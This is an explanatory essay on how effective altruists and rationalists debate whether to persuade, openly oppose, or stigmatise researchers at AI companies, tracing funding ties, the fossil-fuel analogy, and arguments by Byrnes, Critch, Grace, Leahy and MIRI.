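# Adversaries or future allies: how effective altruists approach the researchers who build advanced AI

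## How critics of AI development and the people building it came to share a community

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Many of them treat the risk from advanced AI as a leading cause, alongside global poverty and the suffering of farmed animals, and some think AI could lead to human extinction. The slightly older rationalist community formed around the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and around LessWrong, a web forum whose users try to reason with fewer biases and often discuss AI. Many people belong to both communities, but EA also has roots in academic philosophy and charity evaluation. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, therefore goes too far in treating "rationalist" and "effective altruist" as earlier and later names for one community.

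AI companies, which people in the field often call labs, are the firms that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Capabilities researchers do capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful or more general. AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, especially harm their makers did not intend. Much of it concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers want it to pursue.

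These definitions overlap in practice. A safety researcher often needs a powerful model to study, and a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. The same person may do both kinds of work over a career, or even within a week.

### Founders and funders

Yudkowsky first wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and only later came to think that it would probably kill everyone. In *How Peter Thiel’s Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, the journalist Keach Hagey (2025) traces part of DeepMind's origin to Yudkowsky, who inspired one of its cofounders and helped to connect the company with Thiel, a technology investor. Thiel also paid for Yudkowsky's annual conference on AI. According to LittleSis, DeepMind cofounder Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for the company. Another cofounder, Shane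 Legg, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and was an early proponent of safety work. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who has given heavily to AI safety, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

Some people who feared the technology helped to build it, partly in the hope, as far as outsiders could reconstruct, that a single careful team with a clear lead could take its time. Hassabis has said that as superintelligence came near, the best course might be to stop improving the systems and analyse them in minute detail. The plan depended on having no close rival. In 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others, who also cited the dangers of AI, founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that would spread the benefits widely. DeepMind now had a competitor, and each organisation had reason to fear that the other would reach superintelligence first.

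*OpenAI General Support* (2017) is the best record of how money connected the two groups. In it, Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the EA movement, publicly explains its grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week. OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and the foundation responded with this larger arrangement.

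People still use versions of the foundation's reasoning. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It also expected that being close to OpenAI would help outsiders understand the field and form relationships with its best researchers, make safety work more respectable, and give people who wanted to do that work somewhere to do it. The foundation did foresee disagreements. It had doubted OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, because some breakthroughs might need to be kept secure.

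The grant page discloses that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

The board seat's effect is hard to establish. Participants in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, noted that it is difficult to show what any one board member changed. They also recalled that Altman had offered the seat casually, as an invitation to join in rather than in exchange for the grant. Karnofsky gave it up after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic in 2021 with her brother and other former OpenAI staff. Anthropic presented itself as the more safety-conscious alternative and soon raised $580 million, most of it from rationalists and effective altruists whom that pitch had convinced. The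 movement had now been involved in three of the companies in the AI race that its members worried about.

### The fossil fuel comparison

In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read, asked his readers to imagine a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell worked on "fossil fuel capabilities" while Greenpeace and the Sierra Club worked on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might one day tire of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander wrote that AI safety worked like this. Two of the largest safety teams in the world were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who worried about AI kept founding AI companies and leading the investment in them.

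Readers often asked him why the movement did not act more like environmentalists. He meant fairly mild things, such as showing some disapproval when a friend takes a capabilities job, or campaigning for rules that would hamper the industry. He ruled out anything violent or illegal.

Alexander answered that the case for turning on the companies was "pretty slim", largely for tactical reasons. A campaign of shame would do most damage to the companies most responsive to shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, firms that cared less about safety would take the lead. He imagined a choice between superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044, or from China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the numbers, and that the true gap might be thirty years, long enough for alignment research to be transformed. A campaign could also hurt safety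 work, he argued, because the companies funded good safety teams and gave them the latest models. Most future safety researchers would come from the wider field of AI, where people were neutral or friendly, and a campaign might lead them to see the movement as Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

The argument from dates depends on the replacement effect, meaning the extent to which others do the work that one person or company gives up. If rivals replace only part of that work, restraint by the careful companies delays advanced AI by years, but if rivals replace nearly all of it, the careful companies lose their lead and the delay is short. Alexander had no measurement of this effect and could only guess who would take the careful companies' place.

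He was more open to a slowdown that applied to everyone. A slowdown here means any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI development, from voluntary restraint to a legal ban. He imagined a coalition with trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives hostile to technology and campaigners for fair algorithms. He also imagined rules that the large companies might welcome, because only they would be allowed to do the research, slowly and carefully. The obstacle to both ideas was that American law does not bind China.

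*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, attributes the shared community to beliefs rather than tactics. Safety researchers and capabilities researchers both tend to think that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the most useful tool for getting there. They differ mainly over how hard it will be to align AGI with human values. Outsiders may reject every part of this view. They may doubt that humanity should have long-term goals at all, or think that the obstacles to a good future are mostly social.

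Oil companies and environmentalists do not share the equivalent beliefs, that society should have abundant energy and that fossil fuels are the best way to supply it. Some environmentalists reject the goal of abundant energy, while advocates of nuclear and renewable power want to reach it without fossil fuels. Only people who work on cleaner coal or safer pipelines accept both beliefs, and AI Impacts compares AI safety researchers to them. It would not be surprising for a pipeline safety engineer to attend an oil industry party or found a fracking company.

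AI Impacts cites no survey for its claim about what the two groups believe, but the 2017 grant fits it well. Open Philanthropy expected continued progress in AI to be good for society overall and described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with itself. Shared beliefs explain the closeness better than tactics do, since people do not usually marry or share a house to get access to models. They also make it seem possible to move from either group to the other, since a capabilities researcher who comes to think alignment is harder than he supposed has a reason to stop, and a safety researcher who comes to think it is easier has a reason to found a company. The reply ends with a wish for more people in the position of the nuclear and solar advocates, who would pursue space travel or longer lives directly and refuse to treat AGI as inevitable.

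### A proposal to talk researchers into stopping

Alexander was joining an argument that had begun four months earlier, in April 2022, when the LessWrong user lc asked why people who expected AI to kill everyone made so little effort to get the leading AGI researchers to stop.

lc began with Israel and Iran. Israel has concluded that a nuclear-armed Iran might use its weapons against it. It builds missile defences, but it does not trust them to stop everything, so it also works to delay the bomb: it presses allies to impose sanctions, sabotages facilities and tries to get nuclear scientists to defect. Telling an Israeli strategist that Iran will get the bomb eventually would not change his mind. Eventually is not certain, it may come after the people now alive have died, and each day without an Iranian bomb is worth having anyway. Nor would he give much weight to the worry that pressure might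 harden Iran's resolve, since Iran is developing the weapons already.

In the analogy, alignment research is the missile defence. Many LessWrong users thought AGI was a greater danger than an Iranian bomb, and some had almost no hope that alignment research would succeed in time. Given these beliefs, lc argued, they should value delay even more than Israel does, and the more pessimistic they were, the more time they should spend slowing AGI development. So lc wanted an institution devoted to outreach, meaning direct efforts to change what AI researchers believe about risk or what they choose to work on. It could talk to the same people more than once, test which approaches worked and help researchers find other careers. Because it would speak to people already building AGI, it ran less risk of drawing newcomers into the field by telling them how powerful the technology was.

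Commenters objected to the analogy because Iran is one state with a limited number of centrifuges and nuclear engineers, whereas AI research had many companies, many countries and a large pool of people who could retrain. lc answered that few people could do research at DeepMind's level and that the second tier of companies was far less effective. lc also argued that companies funded published AGI research more because their leaders were enthusiastic than because anyone was buying it, so a wave of departures might reduce that enthusiasm. But lc conceded that such delaying tactics would probably stop working once it was common knowledge that between one and ten billion dollars would buy AGI. Seven months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which attracted a very large number of customers. That weakened lc's argument about the lack of demand, but it does not show that researchers became easy to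 replace.

To show what outreach might look like, lc described a conversation with EleutherAI, which began in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to reproduce OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the open. By early 2022 its volunteers had released GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open-source language model. lc found that many of the volunteers already accepted the arguments about AI risk and traded rationalist jokes, so lc went into their alignment channel and told them, more or less, that they seemed to be hastening everyone's death.

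Members responded with a standard post, probably EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which defends the project on safety grounds. The post argues that important safety research requires access to large models, which researchers with little money can't get without open releases. It also argues that models the size of GPT-3 were safe enough to study, because GPT-3 had not caused a catastrophe. It attributes over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 to OpenAI's publication of the paper, which showed everyone how simple the method was, and says that several well-funded groups were already building their own models. However, EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

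lc had read the post and thought that it made no sense. A polite argument followed, for an hour or so, with Leo Gao, one of the founders, and a few others. By the end, lc reported, some members had conceded that it was a mistake to publish a blog post on rotary embeddings, a method for representing word order in a language model. Some also admitted to a perhaps unhealthy interest in publishing impressive work however dangerous it was. Soon afterwards the group started to use its models for alignment research. lc had "no idea" whether the conversation had helped in the long term, but sensed that it had.

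This is weak evidence that outreach works, because it is one participant's account, written to win support for the idea. EleutherAI had also already given alignment research as its first reason for releasing models, so lc may have had no influence on the later work. The audience was unusually receptive too. One commenter pointed out that most capabilities researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI did not share EleutherAI's worries, and expected the same opening line to go badly there. The episode does show that a blunt accusation doesn't have to end a conversation if the people accused already accept its premise.

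lc had taken the analogy from a conflict between enemies and the example from a civil talk among people who largely agreed, and readers could build on either. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied that capabilities researchers were future allies, while lc's complaint that the whole subject was "quasi-taboo" started a quarrel of its own. Three positions grew out of the dispute. Those who want to persuade put their trust in outreach, and think that many researchers would change course if they understood the risk. Those who want to oppose the work openly argue in public for a slowdown and tell researchers plainly that they should stop, but without hostility towards them. The third camp wants to stigmatise the work. Stigma is social disapproval that makes a kind of work costly to a person's reputation, and its advocates often use confrontational framing, which presents researchers or their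 employers as wrongdoers to be opposed rather than as people to be persuaded. Their conduct may also raise or lower support for the movement's moderates, a change that social scientists call the radical flank effect.

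## The case for winning researchers over as future allies

The top comment on lc's post came from Byrnes, a physicist by training who now does alignment research. He imagined someone who expects AGI to end in disaster walking up to a capabilities researcher, cursing him for hastening the apocalypse and telling him to oppose knowledge and progress. The researcher curses back and tells him to go away. Byrnes thought this was worse than saying nothing, because the researcher would then believe he had heard the case for AI risk and that it was stupid, and he wouldn't listen when someone brought him a better version.

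Accusing a researcher often makes persuasion harder for somebody else. The accuser may never speak to him again, while a patient colleague who might have persuaded him finds him already hostile. One commenter who liked lc's idea wanted a well-coordinated group to carry it out after a lot of planning, because of the unilateralist's curse. If many people can each take a risky step on a group's behalf, the most optimistic of them will probably take it, even when the others think it's a mistake.

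Byrnes also worried about whom a hostile campaign would attract. In his opinion, the people who join movements to sabotage their enemies had essentially no overlap with the people he wanted to work on AI risk. This part of the argument is weaker than the part about refusal, because it fits lc's analogy better than lc's plan. Israel sabotages Iranian facilities, and another commenter remarked that nonviolence was not the first thing that came to mind about Israel's conduct towards Iran. But lc was proposing conversations, career advice and nonviolent resistance, which might attract different people.

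Byrnes wanted the leading AGI researchers to stop, at least until safety research had made more progress, and said he might wish for this if he had a magic wand. But he advised a slower approach, in which people explain the subject well, argue gently and in good faith when it comes up, and keep doing research that might produce a more rigorous case. He also said catastrophe might not be likely, since he knew of reasonable people who had worked through all the arguments and still put the chance below 10%. Anyone who follows his advice has to accept that some researchers will hear the whole case and keep working.

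Byrnes made an exception for researchers who already accept that AGI is likely to be disastrous. He thought people could tell them more directly that their work does harm, and he supposed that this was why lc's conversation with EleutherAI had gone reasonably well. lc agreed, had chosen to be blunt there for that reason, and said that outreach to DeepMind would need a different approach. The two were closer than their exchange suggests, but lc still wanted an institution that would seek researchers out and come back to them, while Byrnes wanted people to make the case when the occasion arose.

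### What a hostile first contact costs

Whether Byrnes is right depends on how much an accusation damages later conversations. The following figures are illustrative and come from no study.

A hostile first contact can persuade more researchers at first but fewer overall if it makes the rest defensive. Suppose a researcher will hear about AI risk three times, and each gentle conversation has a 5% chance of persuading him. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. Now suppose a hostile first contact is more striking and has an 8% chance of persuading him, but if it fails, he becomes so defensive that the two later conversations have only a 1% chance each. The overall chance of persuading him is then 1 − 0.92 × 0.99², or about 9.8%.

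The two approaches break even when the later rate is about 3.5%, so hostility is the worse choice only if it reduces the later conversations' effect by almost a third or more. The result also depends on the number of conversations. With only one, the accusation does better, at 8% to 5%. With ten, at the same rates, gentle outreach reaches about 40% and the hostile approach 16%. The break-even rate also rises to about 4.7%, so even slight damage makes hostility the worse choice. This is a problem for Byrnes, because someone who waits for the subject to come up may get only one chance with each researcher. His argument works best with something like lc's institution, which would return to the same people.

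The example also assumes that the chance of persuading someone is the same after a polite refusal. But those who turn down one gentle argument are probably harder to persuade than average, so the next gentle conversation will persuade a smaller share of them. If three gentle conversations had success rates of 5%, 3% and 1%, they would persuade only 8.8% in total, less than the hostile approach did. Byrnes therefore needs to show that researchers are less willing to listen after an accusation than after turning down a polite argument. One participant in lc's thread even saw anger as a hopeful sign, having found that people get really angry at a strange idea only if they think it might be true.

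### Recruiting researchers one at a time

A behavioural scientist took the gentle approach almost to its limit in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which proposed recruiting every capabilities researcher into safety work until someone had solved the alignment problem. Volunteers would hold one-to-one conversations, which the author thought were working best so far, and run randomised trials to find out which approaches persuaded people. Newcomers would mentor other newcomers, and the plan also included fellowships, retreats and perhaps some wining and dining.

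Because the AI companies could outbid anyone on pay, the author also wanted safety work to carry more prestige than capabilities work, and noted that fossil fuel jobs pay well but have little prestige. The comparison is odd in a friendly plan, because oil companies lost their prestige through public disapproval, while safety work can gain prestige by being admired. Trying to raise one job's standing relative to another's may end up promoting stigma.

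One of several people the author had asked for advice replied in public that the plan was not viable and that trying it could do harm. More than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2019, and the field included hundreds of thousands of people if engineers were counted. Talking to all of them would take at least hundreds of thousands of hours from people who could otherwise do safety research. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. Others might find an organised effort to get them into private conversations weird, or even unethical.

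A supporter of the plan answered that the target was much smaller, because fewer than 1,000 people, at a few companies and top universities, were pushing general capabilities forward. Volunteers could practise in lower-stakes conversations before approaching anyone important. The supporter accepted that researchers who were persuaded would have few places to go, since one safety training programme had taken about 30 of 500 applicants and another 40 of 200. A commenter on lc's post advised offering researchers something specific to do instead, because otherwise the message amounts to telling them to quit their jobs.

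The critic also questioned how much a convert would slow AI down. There is some reason to think each doubling of research effort yields about the same amount of progress. If so, someone who moves from a very large field to a very small one helps the small field a lot and barely slows the large one. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 100 safety researchers, again as illustrative numbers, and ten people switched to safety, the safety field would grow by 10% and the capabilities field would shrink by 0.1%. On this view, the movement should look for whoever would do the best safety research, and many of those people may be students who have never worked on capabilities. If only 1,000 capabilities researchers matter, losing ten of them would remove 1% of that group, and more than 1% of the progress if the ten included the leaders. That makes recruiting from the top companies more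 attractive, but the gain to safety research would still be larger than the slowdown in capabilities.

The critic still thought that better arguments for persuading researchers would be valuable, and that the supporters could learn from Vael Gates, who had interviewed AI researchers about risk. The critic also thought a good strategy would prepare for times when researchers were more receptive, such as after an impressive advance or a frightening accident.

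In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum separates measures that constrain researchers from measures that change what they want. Laws and funding conditions can make researchers build safer systems against their wishes, while good teaching or a professional culture that values safety can make them want to. Baum thinks the success of the constraints can itself depend on what researchers want. This is plausible, since a rule that researchers accept needs less policing than one they resent, especially when regulators can't easily see what happens inside a company. Anyone who hopes for strict rules therefore has a reason to care about researchers' goodwill.

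But researchers who are persuaded do not always change their work. One commenter on lc's post asked why Google would keep paying DeepMind's researchers such high salaries if they stopped producing anything it could use. lc thought the more plausible success was a researcher who became worried but kept the job out of inertia. That person could still push the company towards alignment research and help build safeguards.

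### Keeping the alliance with the companies

Alexander wanted to protect this kind of inside influence. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, he described "a sort of alliance" between the companies and the alignment community, and asked whether to keep it or turn on the companies when they least expected it. He framed this as a choice between cooperating and defecting, but Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, objects to calling caution a defection.

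He feared losing the companies' safety teams, their latest models and the goodwill of students and other future recruits. He insisted that the teams were not just for show. He thought the companies liked AI safety and therefore paid for the teams, but might stop liking it if safety researchers became openly hostile to them.

Alexander also hoped that the AI companies would exercise restraint together. He knew of a team that was trying to get everyone to agree on a common policy about publishing potentially dangerous results, and the companies were listening. If the movement wanted regulation that the companies could accept, it could work with them on the draft. And if Hassabis ever slowed DeepMind down, other friendly companies might join him.

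In 2022 these were mostly hopes. A company can listen to a proposal without agreeing to it, and Alexander admitted that when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was, they tended to say that somebody else was working on it. He also counted access to models purely as a benefit. But a company can withdraw that access, which gives a safety researcher who needs it a reason to keep quiet about the company's faults. Students' goodwill doesn't depend on a company's permission, and critics might well keep that goodwill if they attack a company's decisions without insulting everyone in the field. Alexander's reasons therefore support courtesy towards individual researchers more than restraint towards their employers.

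### Critch's defence of OpenAI

OpenAI drew far more criticism after it released ChatGPT. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, Andrew Critch (2023) argued that people were vilifying the company too much, and that this probably made human extinction more likely. Critch had spent about twelve years working to reduce extinction risks and had helped found several organisations to do so. He defended OpenAI despite thinking AI was dangerous. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next fifty years at around 20%, and he had been an early signatory of the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

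Critch liked OpenAI partly because its products were useful but visibly fallible, which gave the public something concrete to discuss. He also thought it had behaved as it had said it would. But its openness made it an easy target, since anyone could try its products and quote its statements. If critics concentrated on the company that said the most, Critch argued, other companies would learn to say less, and the public would know less about the danger. His concern differed from that of Byrnes, who feared that hostility would make researchers stop listening.

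Critch also gave an example of what he saw as hostility backfiring. He used to find Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta, thoughtful and reasonable on AI, and often agreed with him about the importance of good laws. Critch recalled that between roughly 2015 and 2020, numerous safety advocates were incredibly rude to LeCun, online and in private. By 2023, he thought LeCun's public opinions on AI risk had become much worse, and he partly blamed many of LeCun's opponents. He regretted not speaking up earlier and feared that the public would treat Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei the same way.

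One commenter asked Critch for examples of the rudeness, since the post contains none. Another thought he was giving LeCun far too much credit, because rudeness doesn't excuse a prominent scientist for repeating bad arguments after others have answered them. This commenter added that if the field made such allowances, it might lose the ability to tell real experts from confident people with a large audience. A third replied that who was to blame and how people should behave from now on were separate questions, and that Critch's advice on the second was good whatever the answer to the first. The third commenter also noted that winning over the onlookers in a public argument may require a different approach from winning over one's opponent.

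LeCun's case is weak evidence for Byrnes's mechanism. The rudeness and the decline that Critch saw in LeCun's arguments may both be real, but the rudeness may not have caused the decline. LeCun was also a senior figure with firm views, and a junior researcher who has hardly thought about the subject might react differently.

Other commenters thought Critch was too kind to OpenAI. One found it strange that he was so much harder on Microsoft, which he wanted federal agencies to ban from training large models, when Microsoft could act as it did only because OpenAI had partnered with it. Another argued that some AI product would have alarmed the public sooner or later, so OpenAI deserved little credit for the alarm, while its releases had certainly intensified the race. This commenter guessed, without much confidence, that OpenAI had brought systems like ChatGPT forward by three to seven years,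 but also thought it better than about 90% of the companies that might have existed in its place. Someone else replied that those extra years might have been worth little, because much alignment research from before large language models had turned out to rest on wrong assumptions about what AI would be like.

These objections apply more to Critch's fondness for OpenAI than to his advice. A person can believe that the world has lost five years because of the company and still think that abuse will make it less candid. But Critch's position depends heavily on what he thinks each company deserves. He thought Microsoft was reckless, so he wanted it out of AGI development entirely, and he wanted the world to buy OpenAI back from it and place OpenAI with more responsible investors. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless could accept much of his reasoning and ask for OpenAI to be treated just as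 severely.

Critch was more relaxed about protest, though he thought May 2023 was a poor time for it because the companies were moving towards admitting the risk and a protest would in effect punish them for that. He didn't want to discourage anyone, since peaceful protest is often a good response to concerns that nobody has properly addressed. Most of all, he wanted people to be nice to those they disagree with, including about how to reduce the risk.

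### Insiders as witnesses

Another argument for courtesy concerned governments. A commenter on lc's post had for years opposed asking researchers to stop, and explained why by comparing AI risk to climate change. Climate scientists agree almost unanimously about the long-term harm from fossil fuels, yet getting governments and industry to limit emissions is still very hard. It would be much harder if climatology did not exist and the only acknowledged experts were petroleum engineers and oil executives. AI risk was in that position, because most of the people governments recognised as experts on AI were the ones building it.

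The commenter had thought campaigners would do better to convince people in the industry than to try to create a separate field of AI risk studies. If the engineers and executives themselves said the product was dangerous, campaigners would be in a stronger position than environmentalists had ever been. To get there, they should avoid antagonising the industry, and so should not call for bans, "at least not yet".

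The commenter gave two reasons for abandoning this view. Their median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040 to about 2030, which left much less time for patient persuasion. They also no longer trusted the old view's assumption that alarming demonstrations would make a ban easier as AGI came closer. These are reasons not to wait, but they don't show that insiders make bad witnesses, and someone who accepts both could still try to convince researchers while calling for limits.

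By September 2026 there were plenty of such witnesses. Axios (2026), in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, noted that the companies had spent years warning that their technology could become extraordinarily dangerous, even as their business grew. There were also many demonstrations. OpenAI had just said it had an "automated research intern", and had raised serious safety questions about AI systems that help build more powerful successors. Two days later it announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

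According to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause that same week, arguing that China would not pause and that nothing else would matter if it pulled ahead. Alexander had named the same obstacle in 2022, and it would remain even if every American researcher came to agree with Byrnes. The warnings may still have had some effect, since other officials may have listened and Bessent might have been more dismissive without them.

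## The case for opposing the work openly without hostility

Byrnes and Alexander both warned that pushing to slow AI down would alienate the safety community's friends in the companies. Byrnes also thought regulation would fail, because almost everyone likes technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace, who works at AI Impacts, answered both men in December 2022. She only tentatively favoured slowing AI down. She mainly objected that people who had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious to consider.

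### Why Grace calls caution cooperative

Grace begins with a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction, and about half of the respondents were more pessimistic than she was. These researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, so someone who pushes for caution is helping many of them get what they want.

But a researcher can be worried and still not want to slow down. Two AI company employees differed on this in comments on Ishual and Bagiński's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025). One, who worked at OpenAI, thought dangerous superintelligence was probably the top threat to humanity but still felt good about accelerating capabilities. This employee thought the risk over the next few decades was tiny, and would have supported a ban on dangerous superintelligence but not a general pause, because a pause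 would deprive people of AI's benefits. The other did capabilities research at Anthropic, but thought a global moratorium of a few decades would be a substantial improvement, and would probably quit if large fractions of people at other companies felt the same way. Grace's argument fits the Anthropic researcher well, since a rule for every company would achieve what one resignation can't, but the OpenAI employee would see a pause as an imposition.

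Grace also argues that researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so requiring them to slow down does not wrong them. She asks why "cooperation" should mean that safety people are afraid to say what they want while capabilities researchers build the dangerous machines. She admits that the case would be more complicated if the builders were confident that their work was safe and she disagreed. But she doubts that a responsible person could be that confident, given what the median researcher believes.

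Delay can endanger people too. To show that societies often restrain valuable technologies, Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example supports that claim, but a capabilities researcher who hopes that AI will cure diseases could also use it to show the harm restraint does. The principle that nobody may endanger others doesn't settle whether building or waiting is more dangerous, and a researcher who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand will probably not feel bound by it.

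Grace's best-known point is her objection to Alexander's word "defect", which in game theory means betraying a partner. She replies that if safety people fear the companies' reaction, they should say "we might get punished" rather than "we shouldn't defect". "Defect" makes one side's attempt to get what it wants sound wrong, while the other side does the same without comment. Using the word may also make the other side feel betrayed. If you called every evening with friends "cheating on my partner", she writes, your partner might reasonably feel hurt, even though the evenings were innocent.

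Under the new wording, people have to estimate how likely the punishment is, how bad it would be, and who would suffer it, rather than decide whether speaking is disloyal. They may still conclude that they should keep quiet. If the companies really would cut off safety researchers' access to their models, as Alexander feared, that would be a harm under either wording. But people can weigh a harm against the benefits of speaking and plan for it, whereas appealing to a duty not to betray one's friends tends to end the discussion.

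Finally, Grace asks who "we" are. Even if the safety community would be betraying the companies by campaigning, other people would not be, and many of them have a stake in whether AI kills everyone. She applies the same reasoning to countries. If China is all that keeps the United States from slowing down, then China is in a very good position to propose that both slow down, and someone could try telling people there. Grace had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred wrote back, and she found dealing with them a lot like dealing with people in the United States.

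Relying on outsiders is risky because they may not share Grace's friendliness. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in Transformer, a publication about AI, describes a violent attack that safety insiders condemned but some opponents of AI outside the movement celebrated. The article suggests that safety people warned of the danger before building a broad coalition to turn the public's anxiety into political action. If so, Grace was right that the movement needed other people, but if it leaves the campaigning to them, it can't choose their tone.

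### Whether concealment is lying

Grace agreed with lc that there had been a "quasi-taboo" on the subject. Within a year, others were calling the silence dishonest. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who had helped found EleutherAI, and Gabe wrote that people repeatedly told them it would be great if progress towards AGI stopped, but that this was infeasible. These people said they would advocate something feasible instead and keep quiet about the rest in order to be taken seriously. Leahy and Gabe called this lying because, in their view, hiding a belief is a lie whenever it predictably leads people to believe something false.

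Leahy and Gabe complained that such caution undermined anyone who asked for more. They gave the example of responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add particular safeguards as its models reach particular levels of ability. Safety people loudly endorsed these policies but said only in private that a saner world would stop. This let Dario Amodei present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and Leahy and Gabe were often told that theirs was a minority view even within AI safety. They argued that people who felt trapped by the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss, were keeping it narrow by not saying publicly what they believed.

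The most popular reply objected to the definition. The commenter wrote that hiding a belief may be misleading, but few people would call it a lie, and anyone accused of lying has to defend something that already sounds indefensible. It also isn't dishonest to campaign for a second choice. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can ask for $15 because it might pass, as long as they don't deny preferring $20. In *On lies and liars*, one of the pair later reported a critic's argument that leaving things out can't be lying, because the courtroom oath makes witnesses promise "the whole truth" separately. The critic may be right about the word "lying", but courts presumably ask for that promise because omissions mislead people.

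Another commenter gave a better example than the scaling policies. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal asked Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs. Altman's answer was about jobs. Gary Marcus, another witness, pointed out that Altman had never told the senators his worst fear. Asked again, Altman said his worst fears were that "we cause significant harm to the world". That may have been true, but a senator could have listened to all of Altman's answers without learning that he had worried about extinction. Critics can make the argument from honesty here without accusing Altman of lying.

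Open opposition works less well when people hold more complicated views than their accusers suppose. Leahy and Gabe wrote that the "loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy who had worked on scaling policies. Christiano published his opinion on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day their post appeared there. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered some computing hardware could reduce the risk significantly further if the world united behind it. But he thought the world wasn't united, and that a pause on large training runs in the West alone might move development to places with laxer rules and lead to faster catch-up later. He wanted governments to adopt safety requirements that would often cause temporary pauses in practice.

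Christiano's statement gave his critics part of what they wanted, but he had not been hiding a wish for everyone to stop at once. A third commenter had already worried that the proposed norm would lead people to treat real disagreement as dishonesty. The norm is more useful if people only have to say what they would prefer when asked, and the person asking has to believe them.

### MIRI's decision to be blunt

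The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's nonprofit, had long concentrated on technical alignment research, but by 2024 it had put policy and communications first. Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI's objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI still wanted humanity to build smarter-than-human AI once people knew how to do so safely. In the meantime, it asked governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the agreements and controls they would need if they later decided to stop.

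Duleba rejected advice from several people that MIRI should be more diplomatic, save up its credibility and avoid seeming weird. She wrote that many other organisations were already taking this pragmatic approach, although many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she didn't think a watered-down message could produce the laws MIRI wanted, because policymakers would pass them only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. She accepted that people might discount MIRI or stop inviting it to things for a while.

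This is a milder position than Leahy and Gabe's. If others are already making the moderate case, an organisation adds something by making the blunt one, and it can do so without calling the moderates liars. MIRI also avoided hostility towards researchers by mostly talking to other people. It wanted to reach the public, policymakers and their advisers, especially advisers with a background in national security. It didn't expect to convince a supermajority of recognised AI experts and didn't think it had to. It left protests to others, though some of its staff attended them.

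Duleba admitted it was hard to measure which of MIRI's op-eds, podcasts and interviews had any effect, so her claim that candour works better than diplomacy was mostly a judgement about how people react. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made a similar judgement in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), which he addressed even to people who work in AI policy. He argued that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so they will treat a belief in the danger as shameful if you seem ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the danger seriously if you treat it as an obvious and serious threat.

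Soares and Byrnes can both be right, because a speaker can be confident without accusing the listener of anything. But treating a claim as obvious may annoy people who have thought about it and disagree, and AI researchers are more likely than most audiences to have done so. Soares's advice seems better suited to a congressional aide hearing the argument for the first time.

### Asking insiders to speak

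In September 2025 Ishual (the forum name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński extended the argument to people who had joined an AI company to make it safer but thought that the race could well end in extinction and would prefer a ban. They argued that such people should say so publicly. Those with influence should also press their company to let staff speak without retaliation, and should tell the public if it refused.

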